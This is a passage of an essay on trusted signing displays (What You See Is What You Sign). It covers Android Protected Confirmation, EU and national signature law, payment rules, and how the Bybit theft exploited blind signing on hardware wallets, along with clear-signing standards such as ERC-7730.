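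Customers also have to carry a separate device, and many banks came to prefer phone apps. *AppTAN (In)Security*, from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU), describes a 2015 demonstration against a system in which one app starts the payment and another displays the TAN. Because both apps ran on the same phone, malware could capture a payment, in this case a 10-cent transfer to the tax office, and alter it before the customer confirmed it.

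Android Protected Confirmation tries to put a trusted display inside the phone. Google (2018) introduced it as an optional feature of Android 9, first on the Pixel 3 and 3 XL, and mentioned controlling insulin pumps as a possible use. The confirmation prompt comes from software in the trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the phone's hardware that Android cannot read or change. According to Google's *Protected Confirmation*, the prompt should remain reliable even if an attacker has taken over Android's kernel, the core of the operating system.

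An app creates a signing key that works only after such a confirmation. The phone supplies a chain of certificates that lets the other party, such as a bank, check that the key has this restriction. For each transaction, the bank sends a one-time number. The phone displays a short sentence, such as one asking whether to send $500 to Jordan, and the user accepts or declines. If the user accepts, the phone signs the sentence together with the one-time number, and the bank checks both.

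Malware can still imitate the prompt in an ordinary app, but pressing the imitation's button produces no signature, because the key can be used only after a confirmation from the trusted environment. The danger would be false text with a working button, which the design prevents by controlling the screen and the press together.

The app can attach extra data to the request, and the signature covers that data too. Google's developer guide, *Android Protected Confirmation*, warns that the user has confirmed only the displayed sentence and that the recipient must never assume the extra data matches it. An executor that ignored this warning could receive "Hold gate 3?" as the sentence and gate 8 in the extra data, with a valid signature on both. To prevent this, the executor would have to act on the sentence itself, or rebuild the sentence from the data and compare it with the one the user confirmed.

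The history of Android Protected Confirmation shows how hard it is to maintain trusted screens on ordinary phones. OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a copy of a change to Android's source code, marked the feature as obsolete because few app developers had adopted it and phone makers found it expensive. Each maker had to write and maintain display code for its own hardware, with no shared version. The explanation accompanying the change acknowledged that the more popular alternatives were less secure. Android's programmers later withdrew the change, and OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* gives the reason as an "inadvertent partial deprecation".

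The feature still exists, at least officially. The February 2026 version of Google's technical reference, *ConfirmationPrompt*, contains no notice of withdrawal, although it warns that the necessary hardware may be missing and that the prompt may not work while accessibility services are running. Few uses are known, but Google (2023) described a pilot with the Swiss bank UBS on Pixel phones. An armed force that bought one model of device for all its approvers would avoid much of the cost that discouraged phone makers.

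### Windows from separate networks

Defence staff often work on several networks that must stay apart, and many have a separate computer for each. The Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, which Australia's defence research organisation DST Group developed with academic partners, shows windows from all these computers on one monitor. Each computer sends its picture through a display cable, as it would to an ordinary monitor, and the picture includes coded information about where each window is. The compositor cuts out the windows and draws a coloured border around each to identify its network. DST Group's *Cross Domain Desktop Compositor* calls this border "unspoofable" because the computers cannot control it. A display cable carries pictures in one direction only, so one network cannot use it to send data to another.

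The border does the same job as the label stripe on 1980s workstations but relies on far less software. In 2016, *The Cross Domain Desktop Compositor*, by Beaumont, McCarthy and Murray, presented a prototype that needed no trusted software. The paper, as quoted by Computerworld, describes moving the trust boundary into "the small, well controlled external hardware". The later design does use some software, for the keyboard, the mouse and control of the video hardware. It runs on seL4, a small operating system kernel that researchers have mathematically proved correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, contrasts this design in its own *Cross Domain Desktop Compositor* with virtual machines, which depend on millions of lines of unverified code.

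In a study without any attempt at deception, 19 of 21 participants used the compositor securely, according to the research portal CPS-VO. The compositor would still not be enough for approving orders, because a compromised computer on the secret network can put any text in its own window, and the compositor will add a genuine border. DST Group lists a trusted on-screen review of data moving between networks as a next step. That would be much closer to a trusted display, because the trusted hardware would have to show the data itself.

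The table compares what an attacker would need to defeat to get approval for a false payment or order.

| Design | What draws the text | What the attacker must defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Bare smart card | The host | The host |
| Original e.dentifier2 on USB | The reader | The host, which can bypass the OK button |
| chipTAN, batch payment | The reader, as totals | The host |
| chipTAN, single payment | The reader | The host and the customer's knowledge of what should appear |
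| ZTIC | The device, from traffic to the bank | The device's software, or the customer's attention |
| Android Protected Confirmation | The phone's trusted environment | That environment, or the user's attention |
| Window compositor | The computer on each network | The computer whose window shows the order |

### Suppliers, updates and small screens

A separate device moves trust from the host to whoever makes, delivers and updates the device. Someone who altered it before delivery could make it display one order and sign another. A factory-installed key lets the device prove its origin to the executor, much as an Android phone does with its certificates. But this proves only that the chip is genuine. An attacker could connect a genuine chip to a replacement screen, and the officer holding the device would see nothing wrong.

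Buyers can open a sample of devices and inspect them. If an attacker had altered 1 device in 100, opening 50 would reveal at least one altered device only about 39% of the time:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

An attacker who wanted to deceive one particular commander would need to alter only one device, and inspecting a sample of devices would almost certainly miss it. Handing out devices at random from a large stock would be safer, because nobody could predict which one a commander would receive. The highest grade in the criteria of the 1980s, A1, also required a controlled distribution system to ensure that the hardware, firmware and software a customer received exactly matched the master copies.

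Firmware, the software built into the device, presents a dilemma. Without updates, a flaw like the one in the e.dentifier2 stays until someone replaces the hardware. With updates, anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing key can change what every screen displays. This weakens threshold approval in particular. A two-of-three rule cuts a 5% risk per approver to about 0.7% only if the risks are independent. If all three devices run the same firmware, and there is a 1% chance that a malicious update has corrupted it, the total becomes

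0.01 + 0.99 × 0.007 ≈ 1.7%

The shared firmware more than doubles the risk. Using devices from different manufacturers would reduce that risk, but every manufacturer would have to implement the order format identically. Approvers could also require several signatures on a firmware update and install it only after a delay, so that outsiders have time to examine it.

A trusted display may also be too small to show a whole order. A screen with two lines of 16 characters can fit "HOLD GATE 3" but not the longest IBAN, or an order with a unit, an area, a time window and exceptions. An order of 400 characters would take 13 such screens. Designers tend to respond by shortening long fields or showing totals, which is how the chipTAN reader hid the recipients. Hardware wallets for cryptocurrency have the same problem with long addresses. Android's prompt handles this better because it reports an error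 if the text is too long, so the app has to shorten the text openly or give up.

A key-ring device has to be small, but a device for approving military orders could sit on a desk. A larger screen needs more memory and power, but it can show the same short list of fields in the same plain font, so the renderer need not be much more complicated.

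## What the law requires signature devices to show

EU signature law has never required a desk device with a large trusted display, though a manufacturer could build one today. The law has detailed rules for protecting the signing key but only one sentence on what the signer sees. Germany and Austria once had stricter rules on this, and EU payment law still does.

### A ban on obstruction

*Directive 1999/93/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1999) set out when an electronic signature must have the same legal effect as one on paper. The signer needed a "qualified" certificate, which confirmed who held the key, and a "secure signature-creation device", typically a smart card. Annex III, *Requirements for secure signature-creation devices* (2008 in its consolidated version), listed what the device had to do. Most of the requirements were about keeping the key secret and letting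 the signer protect it against use by others, and only point 2 concerned what the signer saw.

The eIDAS Regulation (910/2014) replaced the directive on 1 July 2016, according to *eIDAS Regulation*, a page by the Austrian telecoms regulator RTR. It kept the sentence almost unchanged. Under its Annex II, *Requirements for qualified electronic signature creation devices*, devices must not alter the data to be signed or "prevent such data from being presented to ...".

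Point 2 bans obstructing the presentation of the data, but it does not make anyone responsible for presenting it, or require the presentation to be complete, readable or accurate. Suppose the officer's compromised laptop displays HOLD GATE 3 but sends the card the hash of HOLD GATE 8. The officer signs the wrong order, yet the card complies with point 2. It signed the hash it received without altering anything, and it did not prevent the laptop from showing the correct order, because it has no control over the screen.

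A device would break the rule if it added a clause to the order before signing, or if it composed an order internally and signed it before anyone could see it. An ordinary smart card does neither, so it easily satisfies the rule.

A deceived signer's lawyer could argue for a broader reading. The words "prior to signing" seem to imply that the signer will see the data. Both laws also require the signer to have sole control over the means of signing, and someone whose laptop determines which document is signed arguably lacks it. But the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, make this reading difficult. Under recital 15 of the Directive, Annex III does not cover the entire "system environment" in which a device operates. Recital 56 of the eIDAS Regulation repeats the point and limits certification to the hardware and system software that manage and protect the key, expressly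 excluding signature-creation applications, the programs that display the document.

### What certification leaves out

Under the directive, each member state designated bodies to test devices against Annex III. A device that met a standard on the Commission's list was presumed to comply.

CEN/ISSS wrote its security specification for this purpose. The specification covers an attacker who changes the data between the display application and the card, and it requires a protected channel and an integrity check on arrival. But it assumes that the signer uses only trustworthy software, so an evaluator tests whether the order changes in transit, not whether a dishonest application sent the wrong order.

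Annex IV of the directive recommended, but did not require, that the data used to check a signature match the data on the verifier's screen, and that the verifier be able to establish the content where necessary. The directive made no similar recommendation for the signer, whom the signature binds.

A signer can still argue in court that the screen was wrong, since recital 21 leaves judges free to weigh the evidence. But the signer would have to show what a laptop displayed months earlier, and the valid signature would be evidence against them.

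### The German rules

The rules under Germany's first signature act, of 1997, directed key holders to use display components whose security a recognised body had confirmed. The 2001 act, published in the federal gazette, Bundesgesetzblatt (2001), was looser but still went well beyond the directive. Under section 17(2), software that displayed data for signing had to indicate clearly that a qualified signature was about to be made and let the user establish which data the signature would cover. It also had to make the content sufficiently recognisable "as needed" (*nach Bedarf*).

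A program could identify the data by naming a file, such as order-17.txt, without showing any of the order's text. The duty to show content is much closer to WYSIWYS, but section 17(2) did not specify who decides when the content needs to be shown.

Enforcement was weak too. The act said signers "should" use such software or take other suitable precautions, but it listed no fine for those who did neither. A recognised body had to confirm the card, while the display software needed only a declaration by its manufacturer. Providers that chose voluntary accreditation had a stricter duty to tell their customers about display software that a recognised body had tested and confirmed.

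The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz über Rahmenbedingungen für elektronische Signaturen* (2001) reproduces the act as last amended in 2013. Parliament repealed the act, including section 17(2), in 2017 and passed a new one to accompany eIDAS.

### The Austrian rules

Austrian law stated the duty more directly in section 18(2), which required that the components used to create a secure signature make it possible to show the signer the data before signing began. The section appears in the Austrian Parliament's *Textgegenüberstellung*, which sets a 2007 draft amendment beside the law then in force. An ordinance added the ban on changing or invisible content that Kain and colleagues later described. The ordinance took effect on 3 February 2000, according to RTR's *Austrian Signature Ordinance 2008*.

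Three weeks earlier, the supervisory authority had asked industry how the requirements could be met. The Telekom-Control-Kommission's *Konsultation zu den Anforderungen des Signaturgesetzes an die Geräte der Benutzer* (2000) acknowledged the weaknesses of a card without a screen. It described malware that records the PIN, starts the genuine signing program and signs whatever the attacker chooses while the card is in the reader. Certifying the signing program would not stop this, because the attacker doesn't need to bypass it. The authority considered complete protection practically impossible.

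The format rules were also hard to satisfy, even with software that was not malicious. White text on a coloured background can be readable on a screen and disappear when printed. Converting a Word file to PDF freezes its changing parts, but the authority had seen table rows end up behind a page's header and footer, and a background picture end up in front of the text. Special form languages could ensure that people signed only what the screen displayed. Nobody would write a hundred-page contract in one, the authority remarked, though an order to a guard post would fit easily. The ordinance did not specify any legal consequences for signing a document in an unsuitable format, and the authority asked what they would be.

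In the consultation responses published by RTR (2000), the certificate provider A-Trust said that, to comply with the act, signing programs display the data without editing them.

Austria began to retreat that December with an amendment, *Änderung des Signaturgesetzes* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2000), under which components that met the Commission's listed standards counted as meeting the corresponding Austrian requirements. Official notes on a revised ordinance, published by RTR (2005), still called it essential that signers can see what they are about to sign. The notes also required formats that give the same result at signing and at later checking, which is close to the equation of Lioy and colleagues. But they placed viewers and card readers in the "system environment", cited recital 15 of the directive, and concluded that these needed no certification, so no outside body had to test the signer's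 display.

Liability might have made up for some of this. A provider of secure signatures was liable if the display products it supplied or recommended did not meet the act's technical requirements, and it could not exclude this liability in advance. The 2007 draft proposed deleting that rule and the duty to tell customers which components were suitable.

EU trade rules also discouraged stricter national tests. Each member state had to recognise the findings of other states' testing bodies and let compliant products circulate, so Austria could hardly require a screen for a card that had already passed testing in another member state.

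The Signature Act ceased to apply in July 2016, and the ordinance followed in August. An answer in RTR's current *FAQ* describes the main concern of the device rules as ensuring that only the signer has access to the key, and does not mention a display.

### Payments: the amount and the payee

EU payment law is stricter, although it protects far less data. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which has applied since September 2019, covers remote electronic payments that require strong customer authentication. Its method is called dynamic linking. The payment provider, usually a bank, must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. In simplified form:

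code = f(secret key, amount, payee)

Suppose a customer approves a €900 payment to a landlord and malware then substitutes another account. The bank calculates the code for the payee in the order it received, gets a different result from the customer's code and rejects the payment.

The link does not help if the malware substitutes the account before the code is generated, because the code will then match the attacker's account. The customer has to notice the wrong payee, which requires an accurate screen. Article 5 therefore also requires the bank to protect the authenticity and integrity of the information displayed to the customer in every phase of authentication, whereas Annex II of eIDAS contains no similar requirement.

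For a batch of transfers, the code must be specific to the total and to the specified payees. A code calculated from only the total and the number of transfers, the two figures that the chipTAN reader displayed in 2009, would not comply.

The regulation specifies the result but lets banks choose the method, so a phone app can be enough without a separate device with its own screen. Article 9 requires banks to reduce the risk that one compromised phone defeats the whole procedure, for instance by using separate secure execution environments and checking for altered software. Banks may skip strong authentication for many payments of up to €30. Military orders would need a different exemption, if any, because a short, routine-looking order can do great harm.

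The payment rules may be stricter partly because banks generally have to refund unauthorised payments. A misleading screen therefore costs the bank money, whereas the maker of a smart card seldom pays when a customer's laptop displays the wrong thing.

### When the key is on a server

Many signers no longer hold a signing device. In remote signing, a provider keeps the key in a secure module on its own premises, and the signer authorises its use from a computer or phone. According to *Assessment of Standards related to eIDAS* (2018), by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a certification body examines the provider's device and a national supervisor checks that the provider operates it properly. The certification requirement does not cover the signer's computer or phone.

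The European standards for such systems, the EN 419 241 series, aim at "sole control", which iTeh Standards describes as reliable protection of the key against use by others. The signer's authorisation is tied to the key and the document's hash, so a thief cannot reuse it for another document. This resembles dynamic linking, in which a customer can read the amount and payee, but a signer cannot tell from a hash what the document says.

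Point 2 of Annex II has even less effect here, because the device is in a data centre, where it could not show the signer anything and could hardly block the signer's screen.

Remote signing could still support a better display. If the provider received the whole document, it could send a readable version to a second device, much as the bank in Alzomai and colleagues' scheme sent payment details to the customer's phone. But the provider could then read every document, a serious drawback for military orders, and a corrupt provider could send the same false text to every approver.

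The EU has since revised the rules on remote signing without adding a display requirement. Better Regulation's *Requirements for qualified electronic signature creation devices* (2024), the text in force since 20 May 2024, keeps point 2 of Annex II word for word but drops points 3 and 4, which covered keys managed by a provider. The amending regulation moved that subject into the main articles and made the management of remote devices a separate qualified service.

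*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1567* (2025) sets standards for this service from 19 August 2027. Its own provisions require quarterly vulnerability scans and at least yearly staff updates on new threats, but add no duty to show the signer anything. Implementing Regulation 2025/1570, adopted the same day as 2025/1567, covers the information governments send the Commission about certified devices. For devices in general, ENISA's *Security Evaluation and Certification of Qualified Electronic Signature/Seal Creation Devices* (2025) still refers to Annex II and a 2016 Commission decision.

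### The rules applied to an order

None of these laws was written for military orders. The US directive on autonomous weapons has a rule on operator interfaces but does not regulate signature devices. An army could still adopt any of these laws as a purchasing standard. The table shows how each would apply to an officer who has to approve HOLD GATE 3.

| Rule | Would the officer have to see the order's text? | Who checks the display? |
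|---|---|---|
| Directive 1999/93/EC, Annex III | No, the device must only not prevent it | Nobody, under the device certification |
| eIDAS, Annex II(2) | No, for the same reason | Nobody, under the device certification |
| German act of 2001, section 17(2) | "As needed", in software that the officer "should" use | The manufacturer, by declaration |
| Austrian act and ordinance | The system must make it possible | No outside body, under the 2005 notes |
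| Delegated Regulation 2018/389, Article 5 | Only the equivalent of an amount and a payee | The payment provider and its auditors |

Article 5 is the best model, because it lists the fields that matter and requires their display to be protected. A version for orders could replace the amount and payee with the unit, action, place, time window and any exceptions. The army would have to add a requirement that the signing device itself display every field and sign only what it has displayed.

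A tester could check this with a laptop rigged to display HOLD GATE 3 while sending HOLD GATE 8 to the device. A smart card with no screen would sign HOLD GATE 8 and still comply with eIDAS. Under the stricter rule, a device would pass only if its own screen displayed HOLD GATE 8 before the officer could approve the order.

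## Hardware wallets: blind signing and clear signing

Of the products people can buy, the cryptocurrency hardware wallet comes closest to passing this test. It is a signing device with its own small screen and buttons. Its owners need that screen to be accurate because payments on a blockchain, the shared public ledger that records who owns a cryptocurrency, are final, and no bank refunds a customer whose laptop displayed the wrong recipient. The device usually passes the test for simple payments, but for more complicated transactions it often displays something its owner cannot read.

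### What the device can decode

A simple payment in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, has an amount and a recipient. Every such payment has the same format, so the device can decode the data itself and display both fields. If malware on the laptop changes the recipient, the new address appears on the device.

Ethereum also runs smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and move it according to their own rules. To use one, the owner signs a contract call, an instruction to run one of the contract's functions with certain inputs. A call to send 1 USDT, a digital token worth about a dollar, consists of the code a9059cbb, the recipient's address and the number 1000000. The code is the first four bytes of a hash of "transfer(address,uint256)", the function's name and the types of its inputs. The number is 1000000 because the USDT contract counts in millionths of a token.

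From the call alone, a device cannot turn a9059cbb back into the word "transfer", and two different functions can share the same four bytes. The device also cannot tell what unit the amount is in. Many tokens count in units of 10⁻¹⁸, and for those the same number would mean a trillionth of a token.

A device that lacks this information can only display the raw bytes or a hash of them, so its owner has to sign blind. According to *Implement EIP-7730 today*, by the security company Trail of Bits, a careful owner would instead have to check the call on the laptop, compare the laptop's hash with the device's, and then decode the call again on a second computer. This takes several minutes per transaction, and the company doubts that many people do it.

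Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, tried to solve the problem with small programs that each let its devices decode one application's calls. Engineers have to write and maintain each program. In June 2025 there were fewer than 200, many of them for simple wallets and none for the major financial applications.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took 401,347 ether and other tokens, worth more than $1.4 billion in total, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed the Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean government, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

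Bybit kept the ether in a cold wallet, one whose signing keys stay offline. The wallet was a smart contract called a Safe, which released money only if at least three of Bybit's signers signed the transaction. The signers viewed and approved pending transactions on a web page called Safe{Wallet}.

According to Ledger's *Learning From The Bybit/Safe Attack* (2025), the attackers placed two malicious contracts on Ethereum on 18 February. On 19 February, after getting in through a Safe developer's computer, they altered the web page and waited for Bybit to make a routine transfer. They did not steal a key or break the threshold rule.

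In *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstructed the next steps of the attack from the altered script. The page behaved normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer from the cold wallet, the script saved a copy of the transfer and sent a different instruction to the signing device. After the signer approved that instruction on the device, the script kept the signature but paired it with the original transfer. The next signer therefore saw the same routine transfer on the page, and the script repeated the swap.

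The swap left a trace because the stored signature did not match the stored transfer. Safe's server apparently did not compare the two at the time. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that a later version compares them and rejects a mismatch.

The table compares a typical transfer from the cold wallet with the instruction that reached the devices.

| Field | Routine transfer | What the devices received |
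|---|---|---|
| Destination | Bybit's online wallet | The attackers' contract |
| Amount | The ether to move | 0 |
| Data | Empty | A call to a function named "transfer" |
| Operation | 0 | 1 |

Changing the operation from 0 to 1 gave the attackers control of the wallet. With operation 0, the Safe calls another contract, which runs its own code on its own stored data. With operation 1, called a delegatecall, the Safe runs the other contract's code on the Safe's data. Bybit's Safe held its money in one contract and its rules in another, and the first storage slot of the contract holding the money contained the address of the rules. The attackers' "transfer" function wrote a new address into the first storage slot of whichever contract was running it, and moved no tokens.

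Because the operation field was set to 1, the function replaced Bybit's rules, including the requirement for three signatures, with code written by the attackers, who then emptied the wallet. If the field had stayed at 0, the function would have overwritten a storage slot in the attackers' own contract, and Bybit would have lost nothing.

Nobody seems to have published a record of what the devices' screens showed. According to a reconstruction by Rivas and colleagues, a device that could display structured messages would have listed the attackers' fields, including the 1, among long strings of hexadecimal digits, while any other device would have asked for a blind signature. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which helped trace the money, told Communications of the ACM that the signers approved without checking the full details on the device. Bybit's chief executive could not fully verify the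 transaction before signing, according to reports cited in Index.vn's *Ethereum launches Clear Signing to replace unreadable transaction prompts with human-readable details*.

Even a signer who noticed the 1 might have approved the transaction. On 14 January Bybit had signed a legitimate delegatecall to move another token, and it looked much like the attackers' delegatecall.

### Three devices, one interface

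If an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each of three independent displays, the chance of deceiving all three signers is

0.05³ = 0.000125

or 1 in 8,000. If they all rely on one interface, the chance is 0.05, or 1 in 20. That is 400 times higher, and adding more signers would not reduce it.

Bybit's signers did have separate devices, and none of the published accounts suggests that the attackers tampered with them. But a separate screen adds protection only if its owner can tell from it that something is wrong. Let q be the chance that a signer notices a false instruction on their own device. Once attackers control the shared page, the theft succeeds with probability

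(1 − q)³

if the signers notice or miss it independently. With q at 0.5, the attackers succeed one time in eight. If the device shows only a hash and nobody recomputes it elsewhere, q is close to 0 and the three screens add almost nothing. Signers may also be less careful when they know that two colleagues are checking, which would make the true figure worse than the formula suggests.

Attackers had already exploited similar weaknesses at the exchange WazirX, which lost $230 million, and at Radiant Capital, which lost $50 million. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends that signers run a verification script on a separate, secure computer and compare the resulting hash byte by byte with the device's. This is a lot of work but seems reasonable for a transfer of this size.

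Sourcify's *We tried to fix blind signing, here's what we learned* suggests an easier comparison. Sourcify, a project that publishes the source code of smart contracts, would have the browser and the device each turn the transaction's hash into eight emojis, so that the signer could see at a glance whether they match. This might catch malware that wasn't designed to get around the check. But a script that controls the page can calculate the emojis for its own false instruction and display them next to the routine transfer, so the two rows would match. The check works only if the emojis compared with the device's come from a computer the attacker doesn't control.

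Other fixes don't depend on anyone reading a screen. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit needed only a simple contract that could send ether and tokens, without delegatecall. They also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed policies. Such limits would have stopped the theft even though all three signers were deceived.

Ledger sells companies a system that combines limits with displays. A central hardware module holds the keys, decodes each transaction and sends the readable version over an encrypted channel to every approver's device. The module signs only after the required approvals and only within rules such as a list of permitted recipients. Ledger says an attack like the one on Bybit would not be possible against this system. It has a commercial interest in that claim, but approvers using this design do not view the transaction on a web page. However,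 they all depend on one manufacturer and one decoder, so their risks are not independent.

A display cannot help if nobody is looking at it. On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in about 20 minutes by targeting its signing system, according to The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026). They took more than four times as much as was stolen from Bybit. Donnelly's *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (2026) reports that Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attacker wrote and that nobody stole its keys. Exchanges let software approve withdrawals from their online wallets because customers want their money quickly. The main wallet involved in the Binance theft had processed more than 31 million transactions. Bitget, another exchange, had lost $387 million in the same way in September.

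### Typed data

Clear signing aims to raise q by having the device decode a transaction into words. Ethereum's developers have built it up in stages, starting with a standard for structured messages called EIP-712. Under EIP-712 an application asks for a signature on named fields, each with a stated type, such as

Payment(address to,uint256 amount)

The device hashes this line to get a type hash, then hashes the type hash together with the values. It also hashes a "domain", which typically gives the application's name and version, the blockchain, and the contract that will check the signature. The final hash, which the device signs, is

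H(prefix ‖ H(domain) ‖ H(type hash ‖ values))

where H is the hash function, ‖ means joining strings end to end, and the prefix is a fixed tag that marks the data as a structured message.

This lets the device display every field and calculate the hash from the fields it displayed, which meets the "same bytes" condition. The signature also covers the field names, so if malware swapped the labels "to" and "amount", the type hash would change and the contract would reject the signature.

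Bybit's transaction was already a structured message of this kind, but its "data" field contained another contract call as a string of bytes. EIP-712 can label that field but provides no way to show what the call does. Some Safe transactions also have many fields. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions* (Coutinho, 2025) includes a picture of a hardware wallet prompting its owner to check the 54th field, with more still to come.

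Readable names are not always enough either. As Sourcify points out, a person can read "swapTokensForExactTokens" without having any idea what it does.

### Descriptor files

*ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), a second standard, provides the missing explanations. It began at Ledger and defines a file, called a descriptor, that tells wallets how to display calls to a particular contract. The first part of a descriptor lists the addresses where the contract runs. The second gives background facts such as the owner's name. The third lists the contract's functions and explains how to display each input.

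For the payment of 1 USDT, a device that supports the standard would work as follows:

1. It checks that the call is going to an address listed in the USDT descriptor, on the right blockchain.
2. It hashes each function listed there and finds the one whose first four bytes are a9059cbb.
3. It splits the rest of the call into an address and a number.
4. It converts the number using the token's six decimal places, and replaces the address with a name if it has a trusted source for one.
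5. It displays "Send", "Amount: 1 USDT" and "To:" with the recipient.

Trail of Bits gives a harder example with four numbers: 500000000000000000, 800000000, 100 and 1715157000. With a descriptor, the owner sees an offer to swap 0.5 ether for at least 800 USDC, another dollar token, with 1% protection against price changes, valid until 8:30 on 8 May 2024.

The Bybit theft shows why the address check in step 1 matters. The attackers' call also began with a9059cbb, because they gave their function the same name and input types as an ordinary token transfer. A device that checked only those four bytes could have displayed the call as a harmless transfer of 0 tokens. ERC-7730 forbids applying the USDT descriptor to a contract at any other address. If no listed function matches a call, the device should display a warning such as "Unknown function" along with the raw inputs.

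Castillo and colleagues kept the format simple enough for small devices. Descriptors cannot contain arbitrary programs, which would be hard for a device to run safely. Sourcify acknowledges in its *Introduction to ERC-7730* that this restriction rules out some cases, but guesses that the format could handle perhaps 99% of all cases.

### Who vouches for the descriptor

A descriptor is effectively part of the device's display software. What the owner sees depends on both the data to be signed and the descriptor, but the signature covers only the data. Anyone who can substitute a false descriptor can change what the owner reads without changing the transaction.

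They could do so subtly, because the standard lets a descriptor mark a field as never shown, which is useful for technical details but could also hide the recipient. A safer option hides a field only if it has the expected value, and otherwise has the wallet raise an error. A descriptor for the Safe could use this option to require operation 0, though Bybit would then have needed another way to make its legitimate delegatecalls.

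Even an accurate descriptor depends on outside data. Anyone can name a worthless token USDT, and a compromised naming service can attach a familiar name to an attacker's address. ERC-7730 also lets wallets insert values into a sentence, so a token's name can mislead the signer about the recipient. If the name ends in "to vitalik.eth", a well-known address, the device may display "Send 100 USDT to vitalik.eth to 0x123…". The real recipient comes last, where a hurried reader may miss it or a small screen may cut it off. Castillo and colleagues recommend displaying the full address beside any name and making each field available separately.

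An application's developers usually write its descriptor because they know best what its functions do, but they also have an interest in making the application look safe. In 2025 Ledger's security team reviewed submitted descriptors and kept the approved ones in the company's own registry. Sourcify thought rival manufacturers had little reason to adopt a project with Ledger's name on it.

The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports the blockchain's development, then took over as neutral host. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) announced the change on 12 May and gave the goal as "What You See Is What You Sign". Anyone may now submit a descriptor. Independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy in signed statements, which follow a companion standard, *ERC-8176*, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. According to Sourcify, a descriptor's presence in the registry does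 not mean anyone considers it safe. A wallet could, for instance, use only descriptors that have a statement from Ledger or from Cyfrin, an auditing company that published the first batch.

Reviewers also need a way to withdraw a statement. In the public discussion of *EIP-7730*, one participant argued that revocation is enough, because a wallet that finds no valid statement will refuse to clear-sign. Another wanted a separate status for contracts that reviewers had removed as malicious. The difference matters on a device that falls back to blind signing, because its owner might mistake a revoked description for a missing one and approve the raw bytes.

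*ERC-8283* warns that if wallets start to block blind signing, the registry could become a bottleneck through which every new contract must pass, so it proposes a registry on the blockchain that needs nobody's permission. An armed force would have an easier task, because a single short order format would need only one descriptor, which the manufacturer could build into the device and reviewers could check in advance.

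### Instructions inside instructions

The Safe's transactions are hard to describe because they contain other transactions. One participant raised the general problem early in the discussion of *EIP-7730*, using the exchange program Uniswap as an example. Many Uniswap transactions pack several calls into one, and a description of the outer call would not cover the calls inside.

ERC-7730 handles embedded calls by decoding the outer and inner calls separately. The outer descriptor marks a field as an embedded call and identifies the contract that will receive it. The device then looks for a second descriptor to decode the inner call. If it finds none, or cannot handle embedded calls, the standard allows it to display a hash of the inner call with the name of the target. The owner might then see a clear heading such as "Execute transaction" above a hash that doesn't show what the inner call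 does. This is still blind signing, and the heading may make it look safer than a hash alone would. Castillo and colleagues expect hardware wallets in particular to support embedded calls only with restrictions at first.

For a batch of separate operations, a wallet may join the descriptions with "and", as in approving Uniswap to spend 1,000 USDC and then swapping it for at least 0.25 ether. The standard also lets wallets shorten very long combinations if the user can open the full version. The shortened version could hide what the user is approving, as the chipTAN reader did when it showed a total for a batch instead of the recipients.

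Delegatecalls add another difficulty because the meaning of the inner call depends on a field outside it. If the attackers had written a descriptor for their own contract that described the function as "Send tokens", the device could have followed it exactly when decoding the inner call and still misled the signer. To prevent this, the device would have to reject descriptors that no trusted reviewer had endorsed and display the operation field in words, with an accurate warning such as "Run this contract's code with full control of your wallet".

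### Text that the contract checks

Coutinho proposed a different approach five days after the Bybit theft. The signature would cover a readable sentence, and the contract would refuse to act unless the sentence was true of the data. The proposal assumes that the web page may be hostile but that the signing device and the contract are trustworthy. It works like this:

1. The contract includes a decoder, a function D that turns any message m into one fixed sentence, D(m).
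2. The web page asks the contract for this sentence and adds it to the message as text t. A hostile page may add a false sentence instead.
3. The device displays t, and its owner signs m and t together.
4. The page sends the contract m and the signature, leaving out t to save space.
5. The contract calculates D(m) and checks the signature against m and D(m).

The signature is valid only if

t = D(m)

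In the Bybit case, if the page had paired the attackers' instruction with the sentence "Send ether to the online wallet", the contract would have rejected the signature, because the sentence it generated from the instruction would not have matched. If the page had supplied the correct sentence, the signers could have read it and refused to sign.

Under ERC-7730, the contract receives no record of what the signer read. Coutinho's method instead has the executor compare that text with the transaction, much as a bank could rebuild the sentence that a customer approved in Android Protected Confirmation. The method would suit signed orders well, because whoever designs the order format also designs the executor.

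Building each sentence on Ethereum is expensive because thousands of computers would repeat the work. The user may have to sign twice, once for the application and once for the blockchain. Contracts already in use would need replacements. Coutinho thought the method would suit cheaper networks that run on top of Ethereum better than Ethereum itself.

Other members of the research forum where Coutinho posted the idea raised several objections in the thread under *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*. One argued that criminals could give a malicious contract an honest-looking description, which would make the fraud more convincing. Coutinho and another member, MicahZoltu, replied that the proposal protects people using a contract they already trust. Bybit's signers were in that position, since they had the right contract but the wrong instruction. The reply is fair, but somebody still has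 to establish which contracts deserve trust.

The same critic said that a short description cannot capture everything a complex program does. MicahZoltu answered that the description is only meant as a summary and that checking the program's code is a job for auditors. This defence seems weaker for a delegatecall, where the summary would have to describe code that the Safe's developers had never seen. The decoder could show only that the Safe was about to run unknown code. Bybit had approved a delegatecall a month earlier, so its signers might have accepted that message too.

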